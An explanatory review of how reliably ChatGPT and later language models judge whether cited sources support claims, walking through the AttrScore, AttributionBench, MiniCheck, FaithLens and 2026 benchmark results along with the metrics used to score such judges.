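# Why ChatGPT is a poor judge of source attribution and is used as an evaluator anyway

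## What a judge of source attribution has to decide

Source attribution means linking a statement to a source that supposedly supports it. Search engines and research assistants built on language models routinely put citations after the sentences in their answers so that readers can check them. Many of those citations do not support the sentences they follow. To find out how many, researchers increasingly use another language model, called a judge. The judge receives a statement and its cited source and decides whether the source supports the statement.

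ChatGPT was an early choice for judging source attribution, and it did badly. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), Yue, Wang and colleagues gave it answers from the search engine New Bing along with the cited pages, and it picked the right label for 55% of them. In the same year, Sewon Min and colleagues built FActScore, a method for scoring the factual precision of long texts, partly on ChatGPT's verdicts. Model-graded evaluation has spread since then, and *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) calls it "pervasive". Whether this is sensible depends on what the judge has to decide and how people use its verdicts.

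ChatGPT is a product, and the model behind it changes. Yue and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* identifies as the model then running in ChatGPT. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded another update to the model in ChatGPT and recommended that developers use the GPT-6.2 family. Scores from 2023 therefore don't measure the models that now run in ChatGPT.

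### Claim, source and support

A claim is a statement in a generated text that someone can check on its own, but it isn't always clear how many claims a sentence holds. "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" arguably holds two. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, found no clear linguistic definition of a claim and settled for whole sentences, while Yue and colleagues split such sentences and paired each part with its own reference. Someone also has to decide how much of the preceding text a citation covers. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, let a citation at the end of a passage cover every uncited sentence before it in that passage. A narrower rule would produce different pairs of claim and source from the same text, and probably a different score.

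The source is the document or passage cited for the claim, but the judge is given only the text a program managed to fetch. For one of their checks, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, which left out the rest of any longer page.

A source supports a claim when a reader could conclude the claim from the source alone. The usual formal version is "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS, which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed in 2021. Under AIS, a statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". In the version that Liu and colleagues used, the hearer also knows the user's question and the rest of the answer, since a sentence like "It fell again the next year" can't be understood without them. Because of the words "according to", the hearer doesn't have to judge whether P is right and can't rely on outside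 knowledge of the subject.

### What support is not

A judge of source attribution has to decide whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Yue and colleagues made some of their examples by altering sources. In one, the question asks which apostle had a thorn in his side, and the answer given is Paul, which is correct, but the altered encyclopedia passage has John instead. The right label for this pair is "contradictory", although the claim is true. A false statement can also be fully supported if it is copied accurately from a mistaken web page. Liu and colleagues chose to measure support because it is difficult to decide whether any but the simplest claims are true, and easier to compare a sentence with a page.

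A source can exist without supporting the claim attributed to it. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) asked ChatGPT 160 questions about agriculture and told it to give references. Of the 450 references it produced, 385 did not exist. Often the journal, volume and issue were real but contained no article with that title. The annotators could find and read 50 references, of which five fully supported what ChatGPT had attributed to them, six partly supported it and 39 did not support it at all. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* treats existence and support as independent checks, and those 39 references illustrate why.

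In the agriculture study, though, ChatGPT had to produce citations from memory. A judge has the source's text in its prompt and only needs to read it, so the study isn't evidence about ChatGPT as a judge. The judge's question is the same whether a system cites from memory, retrieves documents before writing, or writes first and searches for support afterwards, which are the approaches that *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes.

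Being on topic is probably the easiest thing to confuse with supporting a claim. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give the example of a sentence that describes the Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The textbook page is relevant because it is about Taylor series, but it contradicts the claim because it describes the series as an infinite sum. Models have trouble with this distinction too. Six of them labelled the benchmark before a human reviewer settled the labels, and they did not agree on 378 of 1,248 decisions. Of those, 263 concerned relevance, most often because a source was on topic but contradicted the claim. The instructions were partly responsible, since the relevance question also asked whether the page provides supporting information.

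How much turns on the difference is clear from the numbers of Onweller and colleagues, who had 14 models write cited research reports. For the eleven commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were relevant, yet the pages supported the stated facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. (The support figures come from a model judge that the researchers calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, so they carry whatever errors that judge still makes.)

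Finally, a well-supported answer can be useless. When Liu and colleagues asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations were accurate, but the answer didn't address the question. Across the four search engines in the study, those with higher perceived usefulness tended to have a smaller share of accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Four data points are too few to give that figure much weight, but they are enough to show that perceived usefulness shouldn't be used as a measure of support.

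### Three sets of labels

Researchers use three sets of labels for a judge's verdict. The simplest is binary, with the labels "supported" and "not supported". It fits the AIS test directly. It also fits an older tool, the entailment model, which is trained to predict whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). This task is called natural language inference, so entailment models are also called NLI models. An entailment model can serve as a ready-made judge if the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Its usual outputs are "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral", and a binary scheme merges the last two into "not supported".

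Liu and colleagues graded a citation as full support if the source backed all of the information in the statement, partial support if it backed some, and no support if it backed none. They needed the middle grade for sentences with several citations. If a writer states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one source for each claim, neither source supports the whole sentence, but both citations are appropriate. The researchers therefore counted a partly supporting citation as correct if the sentence's sources together supported all of it and none did so alone.

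Yue and colleagues instead sorted answers by kind of error. An answer is "attributable" if the source fully supports it, "contradictory" if it conflicts with the source, and "extrapolatory" if the source holds too little information to settle the matter. In their example of a contradiction, a search engine puts German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31%, but the figure on the cited page is 3.81%. In their extrapolatory example, the answer gives a petrol price of $6.34 a gallon in California, but the cited passage has only a national average of $4.865. A binary judge would reject both answers without distinguishing between the two errors.

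The labels in these schemes do not correspond exactly. Liu and colleagues count a sentence with one correct fact and one contradicted fact as partially supported, while Yue and colleagues would presumably call it contradictory. Scores from different schemes are not directly comparable either. With three labels, a judge can rightly reject a citation and still be marked wrong for calling a missing fact a contradicted one. Random guessing is right one time in three with three labels and one time in two with two. ChatGPT's 55% is a three-label score, so it is a little better than a comparison with a coin toss suggests.

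### Why hand the job to a model

The audit by Liu and colleagues is a good guide to what human checking involves. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and recruited 34 crowd workers to assess the responses. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

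The workers earned $1.00 for each response with citations, which took them about four minutes. Yue and colleagues quote this as roughly $1 per example, but a response often has several citations, so a single check costs less. Still, the audit covered some 5,500 responses, and anyone who wanted current figures would have to pay again after every change to the engines. OpenAI launched gpt-3.5-turbo at $0.002 per thousand tokens, or very roughly 750 words, so a dollar bought about 500 checks of a claim against a short page. Leung and colleagues are interested in judges whose verdicts serve as the reward in training another model, and no team of annotators could supply those verdicts fast enough.

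### Scoring the judge

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same pairs. Suppose annotators have labelled 100 claims and a judge has given a binary verdict on each.

| | Verdict: supported | Verdict: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: supported | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Human label: not supported | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The judge accepted 16 bad citations (false acceptances) and rejected 12 good ones (false rejections). All the common measures come from these four cells. The last column below is for a judge that always answers "supported" without reading anything.

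| Measure | Calculation | This judge | Always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (48 + 24) / 100 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| False acceptance rate | 16 / 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| False rejection rate | 12 / 60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| F1 for "supported" | 2×48 / (2×48 + 16 + 12) | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| F1 for "not supported" | 2×24 / (2×24 + 12 + 16) | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Macro-F1 | (0.77 + 0.63) / 2 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.72 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) | 0.41 | 0.00 |

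Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label. The false acceptance rate is the share of the 40 bad citations that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of the 60 good citations that it rejects. Lowering one usually raises the other. A judge with a lower threshold requires less support before it answers "supported", so it rejects fewer good citations but accepts more bad ones.

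F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the label "supported", precision is the share of accepted claims that were in fact supported (48 of 64), and recall is the share of supported claims that the judge accepted (48 of 60). F1 leaves out the 24 correct rejections, so the judge that reads nothing scores only about two hundredths lower than the judge that reads. Macro-F1 corrects this by computing F1 for each label and taking the unweighted average.

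Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. The judge accepts 64% of claims and the annotators accept 60%, so if their decisions were independent, they would still agree on 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 52.8% of claims. Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it, so it is zero when they agree only as often as chance predicts and one when they agree on every claim.

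Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. Leung and colleagues planted errors in many of the claims in their benchmark, and only 18.4% of its citations support their claim. A judge that rejected every citation would be right 81.6% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

In the first table, the judge accepted 64 of the 100 claims and the annotators accepted 60. If the aim is to estimate how often a search engine's citations support its claims, the judge is off by only four percentage points, a signed difference that Leung and colleagues call "pass-rate drift". Yet 28 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. The 16 false acceptances and 12 false rejections largely cancel in the total, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to know about one particular citation.

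## How ChatGPT scored when it was first tested

ChatGPT's 55% comes from the test of AttrScore, Yue and colleagues' proposed method for checking citations automatically. The judge receives a question, an answer and one cited source, and labels the answer "attributable", "contradictory" or "extrapolatory" (the source neither supports nor contradicts it). The researchers tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and various smaller models on two sets of examples. They constructed the larger set themselves and collected the smaller one from a working search engine.

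### About 4,000 simulated examples

The simulated examples come from six published question-answering datasets, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Each entry has a question, the correct answer and a passage containing that answer, so it can serve as an attributable example without any changes to its facts. Because the answers are usually just a few words long, ChatGPT rewrote them as full sentences to make them look more like a search engine's output.

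To make a contradictory example, the researchers changed either the answer or the passage. They generated wrong answers with a smaller language model, Flan-T5. Depending on the prompt, it answered the question itself, offered a term related to the correct answer, or picked a phrase out of the passage. In one example the answer becomes "Phillip had a thorn in his side", while the passage still names Paul. To change the passage, they kept the correct answer and replaced the matching words in the passage, as in the example where the passage names John. An altered passage is a good test of whether a judge reads the source, because a judge that relies on memory will accept the claim as true.

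For an extrapolatory example, the researchers replaced the whole passage with one that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer. They found the new passage using BM25, a standard method of ranking documents by the words they share with a query. The question about the apostle's thorn could be paired with an encyclopedia article on thorn, a letter of the Old English alphabet.

When the researchers checked 50 simulated examples by hand, only 84% had the right label. They traced the errors to wrong annotations in the original collections and to their own rules for choosing false answers and unhelpful passages. If 84% holds for the whole set, a judge that never made a mistake would score only about 84% on it. With only 50 examples checked, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%.

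### 242 examples from New Bing

The smaller set comes from New Bing, the engine that Liu and colleagues audited under the name Bing Chat. Yue and colleagues wrote new questions for it in 12 domains, including science, medicine, business and AI research. They avoided existing benchmarks because models might have been trained on them. They also looked for facts from after 2021, where the source might contradict what a model had learned.

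Yue and colleagues sent each question to New Bing and kept only the first sentence that answered it, along with its references. A sentence with two references became two examples. They then labelled the examples themselves. The annotation guidelines in their paper swap the definitions of "contradictory" and "extrapolatory", but the sample annotations beneath them have the right labels, so the mistake is probably in the write-up and not in the data.

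### The scores

Yue and colleagues tested each chat model with four differently worded prompts and averaged the results. GPT-4 was expensive and slow at the time, so it judged only 500 of the simulated examples. They also trained smaller models for the task on about 64,000 examples adapted from data for question answering, fact-checking, entailment and summarization. The table below includes one of these, a version of Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters, as well as Alpaca, a small chat model without special training whose failure is informative. All figures are percentages. "Worked examples" means that the prompt included some solved cases.

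| Judge | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, New Bing | F1 attributable, New Bing | F1 contradictory, New Bing | F1 extrapolatory, New Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.2 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 20.6 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, worked examples | 39.2 | 53.3 | 62.6 | 26.8 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4 | 55.6 | 85.1 | 87.3 | 45.0 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4, worked examples | 60.0 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 53.3 | 88.9 |
| Flan-T5 (770M), trained | 59.3 | 64.5 | 64.3 | 27.6 | 72.9 |
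| Alpaca (7B) | 33.6 | 34.3 | 50.7 | 8.6 | 3.6 |

ChatGPT did worse than the trained Flan-T5 on both sets, although Flan-T5 is tiny compared with chat models. GPT-4 scored 30 points higher than ChatGPT on the New Bing examples. Yue and colleagues called that result promising but thought GPT-4 might still not be accurate enough for practical use.

On the simulated set, GPT-4 scored only 55.6%, below Flan-T5's 59.3%. Wrong labels can explain only part of GPT-4's low score, since it disagreed with 44% of the labels and only about 16% are wrong. Flan-T5 also had an advantage on this set because its training data included examples fabricated by the same procedure from a different collection of questions, so it could learn the procedure's patterns as well as the task. RoBERTa, another small model, shows how much such training can distort a score. Yue and colleagues found that after training only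 on fabricated question-answering examples, it scored 63.4% on the simulated set and 41.9% on New Bing. The New Bing results are therefore the better guide to how a judge handles real citations.

### What a constant answer would have scored

How bad a score of 55.0% is depends on how many of the 242 examples carry each label. Alpaca's F1 scores for "contradictory" and "extrapolatory" are close to zero because it called nearly everything attributable. It was right 34.3% of the time, so about a third of the examples must be attributable. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, later cut the same set down to 162 examples, 81 supported and 81 unsupported. That fits, since 81 of 242 is 33.5%. A judge that always answered "attributable" would get that score, and ChatGPT beat it by more than 20 points.

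Always answering "extrapolatory" is a tougher comparison. The other 161 examples are extrapolatory or contradictory, and GPT-4's scores allow an estimate of the split. Multiplying the F1 for a label by the average of two counts, the examples with that label and the verdicts with that label, gives the number of correct verdicts. Adding these up over the labels and dividing by the number of examples gives the accuracy:

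accuracy = the sum, over the three labels, of F1 × (share of human labels + share of verdicts) / 2

Accuracy is a weighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Each label's weight is the average of its share of the human labels and its share of GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4's accuracy was 85.1%, and its F1 scores were 45.0 for "contradictory" and 87.3 and 89.6 for the other two labels, so the weight of "contradictory" must be roughly 8%. Its share of the human labels could be somewhat higher or lower than 8%, but it can't be much above 13%, because GPT-4 would then have given too few "contradictory" verdicts to reach an F1 of 45.0.

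This puts the number of contradictions at around 20 and the share of extrapolatory examples between 53% and 63%. These figures are estimates because the published scores are averages over four prompts. A judge that always answered "extrapolatory" would probably have scored as well as ChatGPT or slightly better.

ChatGPT was poor at sorting New Bing's citations into the three categories, but it could often tell a good citation from a bad one. The unweighted average of its three F1 scores is 45, while always answering "extrapolatory" would score about 24. The three-way labelling lowered its score. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 only whether the source supported the claim, it reached a macro-F1 of 76.7 on their balanced selection from the same set, where any constant answer would score 33.

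### Contradictions that passed as supported

ChatGPT's lowest score was for contradictions, with an F1 of 20.6. If it had used the label "contradictory" as often as the annotators did, this would mean it found about one contradiction in five.

Calling a contradiction "extrapolatory" is a mild error, because the judge still rejects the citation. Labelling an extrapolatory example "attributable" is worse, because the judge accepts a citation that doesn't support the answer. With the prompt that Yue and colleagues wrote for the task, about 70% of ChatGPT's errors were of this second kind. Its accuracy with that prompt was 45.1%, so it made some 130 errors, including about 90 of these. ChatGPT therefore accepted more than half of the 161 unsupported answers.

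There is no such count for contradictions, but ChatGPT also labeled the ones among the published errors "attributable". In one, New Bing wrote that the computer scientist Andrew Ng was an author of a paper, and cited a page listing the paper's six authors. Ng isn't on the list. ChatGPT answered "attributable" and wrote that the reference "clearly states" that Ng is one of the authors.

Anyone who used ChatGPT to screen citations would have kept many of the contradictory ones. These are worse than extrapolatory citations, which leave the reader without evidence, because the source rules out the claim attributed to it. In the Ng case, ChatGPT's explanation made matters worse, since a user who read it without opening the page would have become more confident in a false statement.

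In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same leniency with a different kind of test. They took 200 answers that were only partly supported by their sources and split each into smaller facts. Human annotators found support for 58% of these facts, while gpt-3.5-turbo found support for 93%.

### How much depended on the prompt

The 55.0% is an average over four prompts whose results lay far apart. One of them, the "attribution" prompt, was written specially for AttrScore. It cast the model as an "Attribution Validator" and defined both kinds of error. The others were shorter and borrowed their wording from older tasks. The entailment prompt, for instance, asked whether a hypothesis could be inferred from a premise and offered the options "Entailment", "Contradiction" and "Neutral". These are the accuracies that Yue and colleagues report for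 ChatGPT:

| Prompt | New Bing | New Bing, worked examples | Simulated | Simulated, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 45.1 | 51.4 | 37.2 | 37.6 |
| Entailment | 61.7 | 56.1 | 45.0 | 35.8 |
| Fact-checking | 54.9 | 54.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Summarization | 58.1 | 50.6 | 45.6 | 40.2 |
| Average | 55.0 | 53.3 | 43.2 | 39.2 |

Changing only the prompt, from attribution to entailment, raised ChatGPT's score on the New Bing examples by almost 17 points, or about 40 of the 242 verdicts. Without worked examples, the attribution prompt gave ChatGPT its lowest score on both sets, although a caption in the paper describes that prompt as the best overall.

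Yue and colleagues suspect that the borrowed prompts worked better because ChatGPT had seen similar tasks in training. The vocabulary may also have mattered. "Neutral" and "Not Enough Information" are familiar labels, while "extrapolatory" is a rare word that doesn't obviously mean "not covered by the source". The worked examples offer some support for this guess, because they included an extrapolatory case with its solution, and only the attribution prompt's score on New Bing went up with them.

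On average, the worked examples did not help. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 53.3% on New Bing, a difference too small to mean much, and by four points on the simulated set. The examples narrowed the gap between the prompts' scores, leaving less than six points between the best and the worst on New Bing. They also seem to have made ChatGPT more likely to label claims contradictory, since its F1 for that label rose on both sets while its F1 for "extrapolatory" fell. One of the examples may have encouraged this. Its claim places a museum in the southeast of Buenos Aires Province, its source puts the museum's city in the east of the province, and the answer given is "contradictory". That is a strict reading, since a city in the southeast is arguably also in the east.

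The 61.7% from the best prompt is a generous estimate of ChatGPT's real score, because a user in early 2023 had no way of knowing which prompt was best and could reasonably have written something like the attribution prompt. Choosing the best prompt from results on the same 242 examples also inflates the score a little. Even so, ChatGPT came within three points of the trained Flan-T5 with the entailment prompt, so part of Flan-T5's lead depended on how the researchers had worded their requests to ChatGPT.

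### How far the result reaches

The New Bing set has only 242 examples, so a score of 55.0% has a margin of error of about six points either way. GPT-4's lead of 30 points is far larger than that, but Flan-T5's lead of 9.5 points is only just larger than chance could plausibly produce. The scores for contradictions are the least reliable because they rest on perhaps 20 examples, and a few different verdicts would move them by several points. In their text, Yue and colleagues give GPT-4's accuracy on the New Bing examples as 81–83%, but their table lists 85.1% without worked examples and 84.3% with them. This discrepancy is unimportant because it is within the margin of error.

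GPT-4 was also judging the work of a close relative, since Microsoft had built New Bing on GPT-4. If a model finds text from its own family more convincing, it will accept more of that family's bad citations. In this set, though, about two thirds of the citations deserved to be rejected, so a bias of that kind would have lowered GPT-4's score. It would be a more serious problem if someone used GPT-4 to decide whether New Bing or a rival engine cites more accurately. (ChatGPT was in a similar position on the simulated set, where it had written the sentences it was judging.)

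The New Bing set also had an unusual mix of labels. A third of its citations supported their sentence, compared with 74.5% in the audit by Liu and colleagues, though the two studies counted differently and Yue and colleagues had sought out difficult questions. This mix lowers the accuracy of any judge that accepts citations too readily. On a more typical set, with mostly good citations, ChatGPT would have had fewer chances to accept a bad one, and its accuracy would probably have been higher even if it judged no better.

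GPT-4 also fell short of its 85% on a larger and more varied test. Hu and colleagues generated about 24,000 test examples from a database of facts and added a fourth label for partial support. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o both scored 63.0% without worked examples. GPT-4 had little trouble with contradictions this time, with an F1 of 74.5. It did worst on partial support, a label AttrScore had not tested, with an F1 of 45.6.

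## Whether a stronger or specially trained model judges better

Automated judges of source attribution have improved a good deal since 2023, but how much depends on the citations they have to judge. ChatGPT, an early model, scored poorly, while GPT-4 got 85% of the New Bing verdicts right in the same test, and AI companies have released many stronger models since. Using a stronger model or training one specially for the task can help, but a model's size and price are poor guides to its accuracy.

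### Seven datasets in one test

Li and colleagues tested both suggestions in AttributionBench. They combined seven existing datasets with human labels, converted the labels to "attributable" or "not attributable", and kept equal numbers of each. Four of the datasets supplied about 13,300 training examples and 1,610 test examples. The other three supplied 1,686 test examples and were left out of training to test whether a trained judge can handle unfamiliar material.

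The table below gives macro-F1 on the four datasets that have training examples. ExpertQA has questions that specialists wrote about their own fields. Stanford-GenSearch is the data from Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines. AttributedQA has short factual questions, and LFQA has questions that call for long explanations. FLAN-UL2 is an open model with 20 billion parameters, probably a small fraction of GPT-4's size. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained the model further on the benchmark's own examples. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reasoned step by step before each verdict, but the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 answered directly.

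| Test set | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | FLAN-UL2 | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | FLAN-UL2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 60.4 | 59.2 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 66.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| AttributedQA | 78.9 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| LFQA | 73.4 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
| Average | 69.7 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 77.7 | 78.5 |

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was under four points, and FLAN-UL2, before any fine-tuning, did as well as GPT-4. Asking for reasoning made more difference than changing models. GPT-3.5 with reasoning was a better judge than GPT-4 without it. When neither was asked for reasoning, GPT-3.5 averaged 66.2 and GPT-4 averaged 67.2.

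One of the test-only datasets contains the New Bing examples, and on it GPT-4's 30-point lead in Yue and colleagues' test nearly disappeared. On the 162 examples that Li and colleagues kept, GPT-4 scored 83.3 and GPT-3.5 scored 82.1. Without reasoning, the gap was about eight points. The two teams used different prompts and a different mix of labels, which may explain some of the change. Part of GPT-4's original lead also probably came from distinguishing contradicted answers from merely unsupported ones, which a binary test doesn't measure.

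Fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's average by more than 11 points over its score without reasoning. On the three unfamiliar datasets the gain was smaller, from 75.4 to 81.9, and FLAN-UL2 fell from 81.3 to 81.0. A model trained on one team's labels seems to learn the task along with that team's labeling habits, which don't help on other datasets.

### Expert questions and long sources

No judge scored far above 60 on ExpertQA, which Li and colleagues attributed to its difficult specialist content. They also found that untrained judges did worse on datasets with longer evidence. In a long source, a judge has to find the relevant sentences among many that use the same vocabulary, and the support may come only from several sentences taken together.

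*MiniCheck* (2024), a paper about small models that check claims against documents, gives an example. A summary of a broadcast says that some airlines blame weather and labor problems beyond their control, and that experts disagree. In the transcript, the expert accepts the excuse about the weather and rejects only the one about labor. Three of the summary's four atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each) are correct. To catch the error in the fourth, a judge has to combine remarks by two speakers. Specialist sources are also hard to judge, because a small difference in wording that looks trivial to a non-expert can matter a great deal to an expert.

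Difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. The training data included 4,442 examples from ExpertQA, almost as many as from Stanford-GenSearch. Yet fine-tuned GPT-3.5 gained 20 points over its earlier direct answers on Stanford-GenSearch and only six on ExpertQA. The smaller gain would make sense if some ExpertQA labels depended on information the judge wasn't given. Li and colleagues found that annotators could often read a whole web page where the judge had only an extract.

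### GPT-4o on the same benchmark

In *Document Attribution*, Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2025) reran AttributionBench with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, using a plain yes-or-no question about whether the reference entails the claim. On the four datasets with training examples, three of GPT-4o's scores and its average of 64.1 are identical to those that Li and colleagues had published for RoBERTa, a small entailment model, and the error rates match too. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, and it makes GPT-4o look much worse than GPT-4.

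On the three test-only datasets, GPT-4o's published average is 81.5, against 78.0 for GPT-4 without reasoning. Here the figures flatter GPT-4o, because Rawte and colleagues seem to have computed F1 for "attributable" alone. On the New Bing examples, their error rates correspond to 14 false acceptances and 6 false rejections, with 81 examples of each kind:

F1 for "attributable" = 2×75 / (2×75 + 14 + 6) = 0.882

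F1 for "not attributable" = 2×67 / (2×67 + 14 + 6) = 0.870

The published score is 88.24, which matches the first line, while macro-F1 would be 87.6. Converting to macro-F1 lowers GPT-4o's score more on the other two datasets, where it accepted over 40% of the unsupported claims. Its average macro-F1 is about 78, the same as GPT-4's, so the newer model was no better when given a simple question and no reasoning.

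### Small models that only check claims

Special training looks more promising when the examples resemble the hard cases. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 expands each atomic fact in a claim into two sentences that support it only together, then writes a document around them. Leaving out one of the two sentences produces a similar document that no longer supports the claim. Both documents cover the same topic, so a model can't learn to tell them apart by topic alone.

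The researchers combined 14,000 synthetic examples, made in this and a related way, with 21,000 from an entailment dataset, and used them to train a small checker, a version of FLAN-T5 with 770 million parameters. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten datasets. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50. GPT-3.5 scored 69.6, GPT-4 scored 75.3 and the small checker scored 74.7. Judging all 13,000 test examples cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with the small checker.

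The choice of training examples mattered more than their number. The same FLAN-T5 scored only 61.4 after training on 163,000 ordinary entailment examples. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model scored 61.0, although what appears to be the same model had scored about as well as GPT-4 on AttributionBench. A judge's rank on one benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on another. ExpertQA was again the exception to the improvement, with no model scoring above 60.

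LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* later added an eleventh dataset and ranked Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model, first, ahead of much larger chat models. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports the model's score as 77.4%. These rankings, which include 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have since changed.

Faulty labels had raised the ranking of MiniCheck, a small model with 7 billion parameters. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) corrected or removed about 16% of 1,749 examples from LLM-AggreFact and three other benchmarks. Before the clean-up, MiniCheck ranked second of nine judges, ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Afterwards it ranked fifth, with a macro-F1 of 81.2 against 85.4 for o1. It was weakest on claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. The clean-up may have slightly favored chat models, since the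 researchers looked for bad labels among examples where chat models disagreed with the existing label.

Seo and colleagues also found that including nine worked examples in the prompt improved 11 of the 12 chat models they tested. Worked examples had not helped ChatGPT in 2023, so later models may be better at learning from them, or Seo and colleagues may have used better examples.

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared newer models on most of the same cleaned examples. FaithLens is also the name of their own checker, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The costs below are for about 1,200 examples.

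| Judge | Macro-F1, 12 datasets | ExpertQA only | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 68.3 | $7.30 |
| o1 | 76.8 | 72.3 | $140.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 76.8 | 74.4 | $0.80 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 80.7 | 72.9 | not given |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 80.3 | $11.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 80.7 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 82.6 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens (8B) | 86.4 | 79.6 | $0.10 |

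These results are the best evidence that newer models judge better. GPT-5.2 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. Scores are no longer very poor even on ExpertQA, although only 86 of its examples survived the clean-up and they were probably among the clearer ones. Reasoning helped again, raising DeepSeek's score by almost eight points. FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to be meaningful, but matching GPT-5.2 at less than a hundredth of the cost is impressive. Si and colleagues trained FaithLens on explanations written by a large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so this kind of special training is largely a way to transfer a large model's skill to a cheaper one.

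The scores for chat models are less reliable than they look. Seo and colleagues scored o1 at 85.4 on largely the same examples, almost nine points higher than in this table, while MiniCheck's score differed by only half a point. The likelier cause is the prompt, which affects a chat model but not a dedicated checker. The two teams also averaged their results differently, but that would have affected MiniCheck too. If the prompt is the cause, a careless one can cancel out the accuracy gained from using a newer model.

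### Eight judges in July 2026

Leung and colleagues compared eight judges on citations like those research assistants now produce. They took a long report on 25 topics, from sourdough baking to black holes, and altered about 60% of its claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect, or mixing a true statement with a false one. The report yielded 624 pairs of claim and source. The table shows how well each judge determined whether the source supported the claim, with costs relative to the cheapest judge.

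| Judge | F1 for "supported" | 95% interval | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 0.68–0.82 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 0.65–0.79 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 0.66–0.78 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 0.64–0.78 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.64–0.77 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.60–0.73 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 0.59–0.75 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 0.56–0.72 | 1 |

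These scores are lower than those of GPT-5.2 but not directly comparable with them, because they cover only the label "supported", which applies to about 115 of the 624 pairs. Together with the kappas that Leung and colleagues report, they imply that the judges gave the right verdict on 85% to 92% of pairs. Rejecting every citation would have been right for 81.6%.

Price didn't predict accuracy. The most expensive judge has the highest F1, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came close for less than a twentieth of the cost and did better than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leung and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that no judge is distinguishable from the rest because all the intervals overlap. All eight judged the same pairs, so comparing their verdicts pair by pair could reveal differences even where the intervals overlap. Still, the data don't justify paying 49 times as much.

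The judges rejected about 86% of the altered claims with the subtlest changes, such as a fact credited to the wrong person, and nearly all of those that negated the original. ChatGPT had accepted more than half of the unsupported New Bing answers with one prompt. The examples are too different to compare directly, but a gap that wide probably reflects real progress.

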